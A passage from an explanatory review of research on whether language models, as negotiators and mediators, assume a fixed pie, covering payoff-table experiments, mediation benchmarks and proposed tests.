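If language models miss trades because they wrongly believe the other side wants the opposite of what they want, they should capture the missed value once they learn what it actually wants. In the job offer, a candidate who saw the employer's payoff table should improve from 35 points to 50, the score from the best trade.

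The three views of language models predict different effects from giving them correct information about the other side. If models share the human error, the information should recover most of the missed value. If the strongest models don't make this error, as GPT-5's results in the tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest, they should do nearly as well without the information, because they can learn it during the conversation. If models identify the trade but fail to make it, the information should change little.

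In the car sale described earlier, lists of each other's priorities brought the Qwen agents closer to the Pareto frontier, but most of the distance remained. Cosentino and colleagues report that the two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148. The lists ranked the terms only roughly, though, so even a perfect negotiator might have missed some trades. A better test would also show agents the exact values.

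### Ninety small markets

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Two copies of a model, A and B, each started with a stock of two resources and had up to eight messages to agree on an exchange. One agent held between two and six units of the first resource and one unit of the second, and the other held the reverse. Each could see both stocks. Each preferred the resource the other had more of, and its prompt told it to get as much value as possible for itself. If they failed to agree, each kept its original stock.

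Each model negotiated the same 90 markets at three levels of information. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values. At the next, they also knew which resource the other side preferred. At the highest, they knew exactly what each unit was worth to the other side.

In a market that uses values from the study, A starts with three units of X and one of Y, and B starts with one unit of X and three of Y.

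| | Value of one X | Value of one Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 40 |

For each X that moves from A to B, A loses 10 and B gains 60, which adds 50 to the joint gain. For each Y that moves from B to A, B loses 40 and A gains 90, which also adds 50. Six units are worth moving, so the largest possible joint gain is 300.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
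| 1 X for 1 Y | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 3 X for 3 Y | 240 | 60 | 300 | 1.00 |
| 3 X for 2 Y | 150 | 100 | 250 | 0.83 |
| 3 X for 1 Y | 60 | 140 | 200 | 0.67 |

Suppose A proposes the best exchange, three X for three Y. If B knows A's exact values, it can work out that A would still gain 60 by giving three X for a single Y. B can therefore propose that trade instead, an extractive counteroffer that raises its own gain from 60 to 140 and lowers the joint gain from 300 to 200. If A is running out of messages, it may well accept, because a gain of 60 is better than no deal.

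B would have more trouble judging this offer if it knew only that A prefers Y to X. If A valued X at 45 and Y at 55, another pair of values in the study, A would lose 80 points by giving three X for one Y and would refuse. But B would still know enough to accept a swap of three X for three Y, because both agents gain from any equal swap and gain more from a larger one. The ranking is therefore enough to lead them to the best exchange, and the exact values mainly help each agent judge how much more it can demand.

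### More information, lower joint gain

Erdogan and colleagues found that exact values helped some models and harmed others. The table shows what share of the largest possible joint gain four of the models reached, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | With the other side's ranking | With exact values | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% | −8.8 |
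| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% | +10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% | +13.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Grok 4.3 did better.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 missed less than 3% of the joint gain when they had only the ranking, so false beliefs can't have accounted for much of the loss. They missed more when they had complete and accurate information about the other side, which hard claiming can explain but a mistaken belief can't. Erdogan and colleagues sorted the markets by which agent had more to gain from an extractive counteroffer. When B had more to gain, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with the ranking and 1.50 with exact values. As a share of the largest possible joint gain, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5.

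The same paper's experiment on haggling over a single price also points to claiming. In negotiations limited to one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 97.3% of the joint gain when both sides knew the buyer's limit and the seller's cost, and 68.8% when both sides knew only that a profitable price existed.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna missed 28% and 31% of the joint gain even though they knew which resource the other side preferred. Giving them exact values reduced these losses to 14% and 21%. They then had all the information, so the remaining losses must have another cause. Extractive counteroffers may be part of the reason, since Luna made more of them with exact values in every group of markets, although its results improved overall.

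Poor execution is another likely reason, at least for Sonnet. When haggling over a price, it sometimes tried to accept offers that would lose it money. In one case, Sonnet was a buyer who valued an item at 41.4 and tried to accept a price of 55, even though it had calculated the loss and recommended rejecting the offer in its private explanation. Sonnet made 13 such attempts when it lacked the other side's exact limit and none when it had the exact figures. In 11 of the 13, it recommended rejection in its explanation. Better information may therefore help a model partly by making its own calculations more reliable, even when it has no false belief to correct.

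These effects also appeared when two different models traded with each other. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained 10.8 to 23.8 points from exact values, depending on the group of markets. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points in the markets where one side had more to gain from extraction. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for variation in a model's behaviour when it repeats the same market, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

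### What changes when agents learn the ranking

The ranking matters more than the exact values for testing fixed-pie thinking because it directly contradicts the belief. In the worked market, if A assumed that B's interests were the reverse of its own, it would think that B also valued X at 10 and Y at 90. A would then expect to gain 240 points by trading three X for three Y, and expect B to lose 240. In every other exchange, too, B would seem to lose exactly what A gained, so A could not expect B to accept any offer that benefited A. If both agents firmly believed this and acted on it, they would never trade. Learning that B prefers X to Y would show A that its assumption was wrong.

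Erdogan and colleagues print three conversations between Claude Sonnet 5 agents in one such market. When the agents knew only their own values, they swapped one unit of each resource and reached half of the largest possible joint gain. When they were given the ranking, they swapped two units of each and reached the full gain. When they were given exact values, agent A gave one unit and got two, and the pair reached 75% of it.

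The agents in the first of these deals don't seem to have held a firm fixed-pie belief, since they traded to mutual benefit. A one-for-one swap seems more like caution, because an agent that doesn't know what the other side wants may prefer to start with a small trade. The researchers chose this market as an illustration, though, so we can't infer from it how often agents behave this way.

An experiment on conversation length gives broader evidence. Erdogan and colleagues varied the message limit from two to twelve in six of the markets. GPT-5.1's share of the largest possible joint gain rose by 30.6 points over that range when agents knew only their own values, but by just 2.8 points when they had exact values. Eight of the ten models, all except GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, gained more from longer conversations when they started with only their own values.

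In a two-message negotiation, A has to make an offer without hearing from B, and B can only accept it or leave with nothing. If A knows only its own values, it may easily guess wrong about what B wants. With twelve messages, the agents can ask each other what they want and make up to five proposals each, so they could learn enough to abandon whatever they assumed at the start. Most of GPT-5.1's improvement therefore seems to come from getting the missing information, although some of it may come from the chance to try again after a rejection.

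That result is compatible with models making the same error as people, who also tend to correct their first beliefs about the other side as they talk. To find out whether models start with the same mistaken belief, researchers would have to question them before the first message.

### Markets that make the trade easy to see

Several features of the two-resource markets could help an agent avoid fixed-pie thinking, most importantly that the stocks are public. An agent with five apples and one orange, facing someone with one apple and five oranges, will naturally think of swapping some apples for oranges. The rules give every apple the same value however many an agent owns, so owning five doesn't logically mean wanting fewer. But in ordinary life people who have a lot of something often do want less of it, and in these markets guessing that about an agent is always right.

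In the job offer, by contrast, the candidate sees no sign that the employer cares more about office attendance than salary. A model could therefore find nearly every trade in the resource markets and still assume that an employer's priorities match its own.

The prompt also discourages the error. Erdogan and colleagues instruct agents to compare different exchanges systematically, ask targeted questions when an unknown preference could change their decision, and keep looking after finding one exchange that benefits both sides. They also tell agents that missing values are unknown and "Do not assume a particular missing value." A person given these instructions before a negotiation would probably be less likely to assume a fixed pie. The prompt suits a study of what information agents should share, which was their purpose, but it makes the experiment a weak test of what models assume without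 such instructions.

The models ran at low reasoning effort. More reasoning might have reduced Sonnet's and Luna's losses, though it might also have helped other models find counteroffers that profit them at the other side's expense.

### When the ranking is no longer enough

Erdogan and colleagues then extended some of the markets to six and ten resources. With two resources, agents can reach the largest possible joint gain by swapping everything they have in surplus. With ten, the same kind of swap achieves only 43 to 72% of the largest possible joint gain, because some resources are worth more to the agent that already owns them.

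To identify the resources that B values more than A does, A needs to know B's actual values, not just B's ranking. Suppose A values a resource at 30 per unit and knows that B ranks it fourth out of ten. If B values it at 45 per unit, moving a unit from A to B adds 15 to the joint gain. If B values it at 20, the same move subtracts 10.

Exact values were therefore much more useful with ten resources. They improved the best offer made during the negotiation for all ten models and the final result for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's final result barely changed. GPT-5.1, which had done 8.8 points worse with exact values in the two-resource markets, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the largest possible joint gain.

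GPT-5.1 still missed almost a fifth of the joint gain when its prompt gave every value. That part of the loss can't come from a false belief about the other side unless the agent ignored the prompt. The 16.6 points it gained from seeing the values could equally have come from correcting a false belief or from learning facts that no negotiator could have guessed. The experiment covered only 12 markets of each size, made from six basic ones, and B had more to gain from extraction in all six.

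### Ignorance and bias can produce the same improvement

If a negotiator does better after being told the other side's priorities, that shows the negotiator didn't know them, but not that the negotiator believed something false. A job candidate who is convinced that the employer shares their priorities and one who has no idea what the employer wants might both settle for the midpoint on every issue. Seeing the employer's payoff table would help both equally, although only the first had a fixed-pie belief.

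Agents' statements during a negotiation also don't establish whether they believe the pie is fixed. In one of the mixed negotiations that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 stated that no beneficial trade existed. A Gemini agent challenged this, and the two then made the best possible exchange. GPT-5.1 may have believed that the pie was fixed, but it may also have miscalculated or been bluffing. In another negotiation, it called its counteroffer "more balanced" when the offer would have raised its share from 26.7% to 93.3%.

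The kinds of errors models make can help separate ignorance from bias. A negotiator who is merely ignorant should make errors in all directions, whereas one with a fixed-pie belief should keep attributing their own priorities to the other side. The negotiations over jobs and supply contracts that Li and colleagues studied show some of the second pattern. As described earlier, a model that read a finished conversation was 15 percentage points less accurate about a negotiator's top priority when its own payoff table had the opposite priorities.

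Li and colleagues also asked the model for a confidence rating, which could help distinguish a belief from a guess. On a scale where 1 is certainty, the average was 0.537 when the model named the right top priority and 0.520 when it named the wrong one. These ratings suggest that the model was guessing, and using its own priorities when it had no better evidence. But models can report their confidence inaccurately, so the ratings are only weak evidence against a firm belief.

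Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by how accurately the model described the two sides afterwards. The deals in the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available joint value, and those in the less accurate half lost 21.3%. If false beliefs were the main cause of the loss, we would expect a much larger difference. The more accurate half did find the best outcome on the compatible issue more often, 26.7% of the time compared with 18.8%.

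This comparison could understate the effect of beliefs. One model answered all the questions, even about conversations in which a different model had negotiated, so its answers may not match what the negotiators believed. A poor measure of belief will correlate only weakly with results even if beliefs matter a great deal. The questions also came after the negotiation, when a wrong belief might already have affected the deal and then faded.

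### What models can learn from a conversation

Researchers have tested for several years whether language models can tell what negotiators want from what they say. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of people negotiating with each other. In one set, two campers divided packages of food, water and firewood. For each camper, a package of the most important item was worth 5 points, the next 4 and the least important 3. A model read the conversation from one camper's point of view and had to name the other's top priority.

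GPT-4 picked the right item out of three 79.2% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 70% of the time, while four smaller open models scored between 35 and 48%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 improved as it read more of the conversation, so it was apparently using what the campers said.

A high score here doesn't rule out projection. A model that always assumed the other camper shared its priorities would be right whenever the two sets of priorities matched. Li and colleagues warn about this problem in their own work and recommend reporting results separately for pairs with similar and opposed priorities.

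The models did much worse with transcripts of job interviews covering five issues. GPT-3.5 named the recruiter's top priority 19.3% of the time, about as often as it would have by chance. A smaller model that Kwon and colleagues had trained for the task reached 20.2%. The recruiters may not have revealed what mattered most to them, which would have made it hard for any reader to identify.

Kwon and colleagues found another possible reason for missed trades. As the models read more of a conversation, they got better at identifying the other side's priorities but worse at identifying their own. GPT-4 could always name its own least important item before the conversation began, but only 75% of the time during it. An agent that misjudges its own priorities might understand the other side correctly and still give away the wrong item. The models also failed to use a clear opening in their counteroffers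 when one camper said they were good at making fires and could give up all the wood.

Results for models newer than GPT-4 have been more favourable. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, found that newer models could infer an opponent's unknown preferences in several kinds of negotiation. In some cases, the models did better than established methods designed for the purpose, despite having no training for it.

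Models may still leave some of the evidence unused when asked directly what the other side wants. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to pick up signals from the conversation. It combines these with the offers each side makes and uses the rules of probability to update an estimate of the other side's preferences. This gave better results than asking the language model directly or using the offers alone. The method assumes that everyone speaks sincerely, which real negotiators often don't.

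All of these studies measure what a model concludes after seeing some evidence. A fixed-pie belief is something a negotiator assumes without evidence, so even a model that reads conversations very well could begin every negotiation with the wrong assumption.

### Asking before the talks begin

The most direct test would be to give a model its own payoff table and ask it to fill in a blank copy of the other side's before the negotiation starts. Thompson and Hastie used blank tables to measure what people believed, but no published study appears to have asked language models for the other side's table before the talks. Kwon and colleagues questioned models before the conversation started, but only about the scenario and the model's own points. Li and colleagues waited until the conversation was over to ask about the other side's priorities.

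A good version of the test would draw the two sides' priorities independently. If each side's top priority were equally likely to be any of five issues, the two would match in 20% of trials, so a model that predicted a match in 60% would be projecting its own priorities onto the other side. To show whether the model assumes disagreement without a reason, the scenario should also include issues that either side might reasonably want settled in either direction, such as the location of an office. Salary would not work for this, because it is common sense to expect an employer to prefer a lower one.

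The researchers would also need to know whether the model's own table caused the error. They could put the same question to a copy of the model that was given the scenario but no table. If that copy gave similar answers, the error would probably come from general assumptions about jobs and employers. If the model's answers changed whenever its own priorities changed, it would more likely be projecting those priorities onto the other side.

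The model should be able to reply "don't know" or give a probability for each possibility, so that it doesn't have to invent an answer. The researchers could then let the model negotiate, ask the same questions after a few messages, and rerun the negotiation with the other side's true table in the prompt. The answers and the deals together would help separate causes that look alike in a finished contract.

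| First guess about the other side | Effect of giving the model the true table | Most likely cause of the missed value |
|---|---|---|
| Own table in reverse, with high confidence | Most of the loss disappears | Fixed-pie belief |
| "Don't know", or guesses with no pattern | Most of the loss disappears | Ignorance |
| Any | The loss remains and extractive counteroffers are common | Hard claiming |
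| Any | The loss remains and the model miscalculates or drops terms | Poor execution |

A model might fill in the table correctly but not act on it. In Davidson and colleagues' games, models sometimes made offers that contradicted their own guesses. The researchers would therefore have to check whether a model's opening offer fits the table it has just completed.

Strong models might also recognise the exercise from negotiation textbooks and assume that the other side has different priorities, because in textbook cases it usually does. That answer would look free of fixed-pie thinking but would be equally unsupported by evidence. Drawing the two sides' priorities independently would reveal this assumption too, since the model would predict matching priorities less than 20% of the time. Including some scenarios with no possible trade would show whether it also expects a mutual gain where none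 exists.

The first part of the test would take little work, because it requires only one answer per scenario and no negotiation. Researchers could have people fill in the same tables for the same scenarios and compare their starting assumptions directly with the models'.

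## Whether models acting as mediators find settlements that serve both sides

A mediator is a neutral third party who helps people settle a dispute but cannot impose a settlement. In the job offer, the candidate could privately tell a mediator that a step of salary is worth twice as much to them as a step of remote days. They might hesitate to tell the employer, who could then demand that they give up all the remote days in return for a small raise. The employer could privately tell the mediator that office attendance matters twice as much to it as salary. The mediator can then compare their priorities, notice that both sides prefer the same office, and propose the package worth 50 points to each.

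Many professional mediators work partly in this way. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 of them in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen used caucuses, or private meetings with one side at a time. One mediator retold a textbook story about two people who both want the same orange. A mediator who doesn't ask why they want it will probably cut it in half, but one who asks may learn that one person wants the pulp and the other the rind, so both can get all they want.

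Some mediators don't think it is their job to find the best package. Most of those interviewed avoided prescribing solutions, although business and small-claims mediators were more directive. Many judged their success by whether the two sides could talk civilly afterwards.

Fixed-pie thinking takes a slightly different form in a mediator, who has no payoff table of their own to reverse. After hearing the candidate, a mediator with this belief would assume that the employer wants the opposite on every issue and cares about each one as much as the candidate does. Every deal would then appear to be worth 70 points in total, leaving the mediator only to divide them fairly. The mediator would recommend the middle level on every issue, which both sides might welcome.

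Studying mediators also helps separate the causes of a bad deal. A mediator doesn't get a share of the joint gain, so trying to claim more for itself can't explain a poor proposal. The remaining explanations are a false belief, missing information and poor execution.

### How well people do as third parties

People who watch a negotiation from outside can also misjudge it. Thompson and Kim (2000), in *How the Quality of Third Parties' Settlement Solutions Are Affected*, showed observers videotaped negotiations and asked them to recommend a settlement. The negotiators got on well in half of the tapes and badly in the other half. The researchers told some observers that this behaviour was genuine and others that it was a tactic. Observers recommended the most efficient settlements when they saw a good relationship they believed was genuine, and significantly less efficient ones when they saw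 a bad relationship they believed was genuine.

The observers may have taken hostility as a sign that the two sides had opposing interests, but two people who dislike each other can still want the same office location. Thompson and Kim advise mediators to focus on the issues rather than the emotional tone.

A mediator's approach also seems to affect the outcome. *Settlements and Resolutions* describes a 1994 study by Kressel and colleagues that distinguished divorce mediators who tried to solve the couple's underlying problem from those who aimed for a settlement. The problem-solving style led to more integrative agreements and better long-term relationships.

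Mediators can contribute less when price is the only issue. Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992) found in *The Effect of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* that using a mediator did not change the selling price of a property. Using an agent raised the price and made the talks more likely to fail.

Another way to find missed trades is to look for them after reaching an agreement, as the Harvard economist Howard Raiffa suggested in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985). Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that the parties pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they can improve it.

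Suppose the candidate and the employer have agreed on the middle of every issue. The 35 points each gets become their new walk-away value, so neither will accept less. Both can now discuss their priorities with less fear, because the worst result is the deal they already have. They could still argue over the 30 points they missed. For example, the employer might hold out for a salary one level below the top, which would give it 55 points and the candidate 40, but both would still do better than in the original deal.

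A mediator could also suggest improving a signed deal. This is a good test of the mediator's beliefs, because a mediator who thinks every deal is worth 70 points in total will see nothing to improve.

### A mediator told to maximise joint gain

Erdogan and colleagues added a mediator to the resource markets described earlier, in which two copies of a model trade two resources. The mediator was a third copy of the same model, told to maximise the two sides' combined gain. It proposed a trade, which went ahead only if each side privately accepted it. The researchers compared mediation with direct talks in the same 30 markets, in all of which agent B had more to gain from an extractive counteroffer.

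With exact values, the mediator came close to the largest possible joint gain. In direct talks, by contrast, all four models did better with only a ranking of the other side's preferences than with exact values. With the ranking or less information, direct talks produced a higher joint gain than mediation.

The earlier market example may explain why mediation did so well with exact values. The best trade gives A 240 points and B only 60. In direct talks, B can reply with an extractive counteroffer that raises its gain to 140. Under the mediator's rules, B can only accept the 60 points or reject the trade and get nothing.

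The model therefore seems able to find the best trade when it has the values and no share of its own to increase. This supports the view that some of the loss in direct talks comes from hard claiming. However, Erdogan and colleagues point out that they changed the model's goal, the prompt and the form of the conversation at once, so they can't attribute the result to any one of these. The deal with the largest joint gain can also split that gain very unevenly, and a human B might refuse a deal that gave A four times as much.

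The poor results with limited information are harder to interpret. The ranking alone is enough to identify the best trade in these markets, since both sides gain more from a larger equal swap. The mediator may have been cautious or reasoned badly, or one of the sides may have rejected a good proposal. The experiment measured joint gain, but only for a mediator that worked from the information it was given. Agents in direct talks could learn from each other's messages, while the mediator, unlike a human one, couldn't talk privately with either side before making its proposal.

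Computer scientists have also designed mediators that search for the best deal without a language model. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes one that looks for the contract with the largest sum of the parties' payoffs, even when the value of one issue depends on another. It divides the issues into groups connected by a few shared issues. For every setting of the shared issues, it finds the best settings within each group separately.

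Splitting the issues into groups can save a great deal of work. Twenty yes-or-no issues allow 1,048,576 possible contracts. If two shared issues connect two groups of nine, the mediator only has to check 512 combinations in each group for each of the four settings of the shared issues, which makes 4,096 checks in total. Such a mediator can't hold a fixed-pie belief, because it adds up whatever payoffs it has. But someone still has to find out those payoffs, and a language model may be able to help by talking to the parties.

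### Consensus and joint gain

Most tests of language models as mediators score consensus, meaning how far the parties agree by the end. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, a benchmark for mediators, define it as follows. A language model rates the parties' agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. The researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. They then compare the result with a mediator, S(med), to the result of the same dispute without one, S(unmed):

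- Consensus gain = 100 × (S(med) − S(unmed)) / (1 − S(unmed))

If a dispute ends with agreement at 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has closed a third of the gap to full agreement, for a consensus gain of 33. Full agreement gives a gain of 100 whatever the parties have agreed to, so three possible settlements of the job offer would get the same score.

| Settlement that both sides fully accept | Consensus gain | Joint gain | Efficiency |
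|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest salary, most remote days, worst location | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Middle on everything | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Salary traded for remote days, best location | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

If the parties accept, a mediator who always splits the difference can get a perfect consensus score without learning what either side cares about. A high score is therefore not evidence that a mediator is free of fixed-pie thinking.

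Consensus still matters. If the candidate and the employer would otherwise fail to agree and get nothing, a mediator who persuades them to accept the midpoint adds 70 points, while finding the best package would add only 30 more. A consensus score can reflect the 70-point gain, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining 30 points the mediator found.

### Simulated disputes

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six cases from teaching materials by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, each with several parties and topics. In one, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 played either a generic mediator with simple instructions or a "socially intelligent" one that looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and communication failures before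 choosing how to respond.

GPT-4.1 also rated how far each pair of parties agreed, based on their goals, their understanding of the problem, the terms, their tone and how they made decisions. The table shows how many percentage points the average rating rose between the first ten turns and the last ten. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
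|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set behaviour | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator helped most when the parties were competing. When they were avoiding conflict, consensus rose more without a mediator. This may not mean the mediator failed, because people who avoid a subject can seem to agree until someone asks them about it.

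Liu and colleagues noticed something similar in individual conversations, where consensus often fell immediately after a mediator's intervention that another model judged skilful. They attribute this partly to resistance from the parties and partly to "constructive friction", in which a mediator brings hidden disagreements into the open. Finding a trade in the job offer could cause the same friction. A mediator who asks the candidate what they would give up for a higher salary invites them to state a demand, and an evaluator might rate that demand as showing less agreement than a vague promise to be flexible.

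The study did not measure joint gain. Each party's instructions ranked the options within each topic, which could reveal a compatible issue if all the parties ranked the same option first. But these rankings don't show how much each topic matters compared with the others, which logrolling depends on.

SoCRATES covers a wider range of disputes. Yun and colleagues had language models search the web for real conflicts in eight areas, including healthcare, law and international relations, and turn them into scenarios. They kept 40 scenarios in which the parties never reached agreement in three trial runs without a mediator. They then varied the number of parties, their behaviour, emotions and cultural background, and the length of the dispute's history. Eight models each mediated 600 disputes.

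The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, had an average consensus gain of 34.4, meaning it closed about a third of the gap. The worst, Qwen3-30B, closed 15.7%. The average gain was 41.3 in disputes over buying and selling but only 16.6 in conflicts within organisations. Intervening quickly did not help much by itself, since the two models that responded fastest were among the least successful.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Both proprietary models tested were lighter versions, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the other six were open models. The scores also don't show whether a mediator failed because it assumed that the parties' interests were opposed or for another reason, such as being unable to calm two angry people.

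SoCRATES comes closer than PROMEDIATE to allowing a test of joint gain, because each party divides 100 points among the topics by importance. The mediator can't see these weights and has to infer them from the conversation. But the consensus score weights every topic equally, so agreement on a topic that neither party cares about raises the score as much as settling the main dispute.

### When agreement hides dissatisfaction

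Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, measured satisfaction as well as consensus. They took 330 civil disputes from a database released by China's Supreme People's Court and generated more than 14,000 simulated mediations, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. The mediator first proposed a solution based on the facts and the law, and the parties then discussed it. The researchers also varied how the simulated parties handled conflict. The table shows consensus and satisfaction, each on a scale from 0 to 100, when everyone in a dispute took the same approach.

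| Approach of all parties | All accept the solution | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating (seeking a solution that suits everyone) | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Compromising (meeting in the middle) | 99% | 75.3 | 58.7 |
| Accommodating (putting others first) | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Competing | 11% | 33.0 | 35.0 |

Accommodating parties reached about as much consensus as collaborating ones but were less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while their needs remain unmet. The candidate in the job offer, for example, might accept the lowest salary to avoid an argument.

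The comparison between compromising and collaborating is even more relevant to fixed-pie thinking, because compromising parties aim for the middle while collaborating parties look for a solution that is better for everyone. Their consensus scores differ by only one point, so an evaluator could hardly tell them apart from that score alone. Their satisfaction scores differ by 2.4 points, which is not statistically significant.

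Satisfaction is a poor substitute for joint gain, however, because people can be happy with a bad deal when they don't know a better one was possible. The disputes also had no payoff tables, so it is unclear whether the collaborating parties reached better settlements or only said they were happier because their instructions made them more positive. People also disagree about how satisfied a party sounds. When legal experts rated 50 cases, their agreement with the model's satisfaction ratings was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 for its consensus ratings.

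### Disputes with real people

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) measured joint gain in an experiment with people. They used a scenario from KODIS, a collection of simulated disputes. In the scenario, a buyer believes that an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund, each side has posted a negative review of the other, and either might want an apology.

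Earlier studies with KODIS mostly judged a mediator's messages. As Hale and Gratch describe them, one study gave a language model recorded disputes and asked what it would have said as mediator. Outside raters preferred its messages to those of inexperienced human mediators. A follow-up found that human mediators got better results when they acted more as the model would have advised.

In the new experiment, 164 people played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Of the disputes, 59 had no mediator, 50 had a human mediator recruited online, and 55 had an AI mediator. GPT-5-mini decided when the AI mediator should speak, and GPT-5 wrote its messages. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each one. Both the human and AI mediators could see the two sides' priorities.

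The researchers added up the points that the two sides got from their settlement and counted a walk-away as zero. They also calculated how much the two sides' priorities differed:

- Integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' weights

Integrative potential is 0 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund. Integrative potential would be about 0.08 if the seller had the average weights and about 0.77 if the seller cared only about removing the buyer's review.

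The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators in joint points appeared to grow as integrative potential rose, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). The analysis did not include disputes without a mediator, so it can't show whether the AI mediator created more value than having no mediator.

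Counting walk-aways as zero also makes it hard to tell better settlements from more frequent ones. Suppose the buyer and a seller with average weights agree on a partial refund and remove both reviews. Together they get about 94 points, not counting apologies. A full refund would add 9 points, for a total of 103, because the buyer cares more about the refund than the seller does. That gain is small compared with the 94 points they would lose by failing to agree.

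Disputes with the AI mediator ended without agreement 47% of the time, compared with 58% for human mediators and 54% with no mediator. These differences could be due to chance, but even a small difference in settlement rates could greatly change the average joint points. When priorities differed, the AI mediator may have produced better trades, or it may only have persuaded more people to settle.

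The mediators' messages are clearer evidence. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it suggested that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund or keep it with a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator said only that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises".

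A mediator who thought that every gain for one side was a loss for the other would have little reason to propose packages like these, so GPT-5's frequent suggestions are some evidence against fixed-pie thinking. But GPT-5's messages also contained more of nearly everything, fitting an average of 3.1 categories each, compared with 1.1 for the human messages. Hale and Gratch also did not report whether the suggested trade-offs matched what the two sides cared about, so we can't tell from their counts whether the suggestions were good ones.

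The human mediators were crowd workers who had read short instructions, so professionals might do much better. The crowd workers could see both parties' priorities but still seldom proposed a trade. Unlike the human mediators, the AI mediator reduced negative emotion in the sellers' messages, which may have made its suggestions easier to accept.

### Preparing one side before the talks

Mediators can talk privately with each party before the parties meet, which is known as pre-mediation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey in which 34% of mediators skipped substantive pre-mediation conversations in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases. They built a system to hold these conversations, using GPT-4o in four roles. One part talked to the person, another estimated the person's preferences, a third checked each message before it went out,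 and a fourth wrote a summary for a human mediator.

Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system and 18 to a professional mediator, for about ten minutes each. The system estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Students in both groups became more confident of a good outcome for everyone, but neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side.

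The system also affirmed what the student said in 36.6% of its messages, almost twice the professionals' rate of 18.9%, which could make trades harder to find. On a five-point scale, students rated the three issues an average of 0.20 points more important after talking to the system and 0.36 points less important after talking to a professional. Logrolling requires someone to be willing to give way on an issue. A candidate who leaves a preparatory conversation convinced that salary, remote days and location are all essential will have no issue to concede in a trade.

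Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. In a second study with 22 students, affirmation fell to 16.8% of messages. These students became significantly more confident about negotiating, unlike users of the first version. Trust in the mediator rose significantly only in the first study.

No negotiation followed in either study, so the researchers couldn't measure joint gain. The system also knew nothing about the fictional roommates' preferences, so, as Bergen and Kraus acknowledge, it couldn't identify trades that depended on them. Someone would have to compare summaries from all the parties to find those trades. The more accurate estimates of each person's preferences would help with that comparison, provided the conversation hadn't made everyone more rigid.

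### How to test a mediator for fixed-pie thinking

A direct test would give the model only one side's private account and ask it to fill in the other side's payoff table, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. In the job offer, the model would get the candidate's account in one trial and the employer's in another. If it filled in each missing table by reversing the preferences it had been given, including for the office location, it would be treating the two sides' interests as opposed without evidence.

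The researchers would then let the model question each side in private and propose a package. The package would show whether the model had split every difference, missed only the trade between salary and remote days, or missed only the shared preference for one office. The researchers should score this proposal separately from the final result, because a party may reject an excellent package out of anger.

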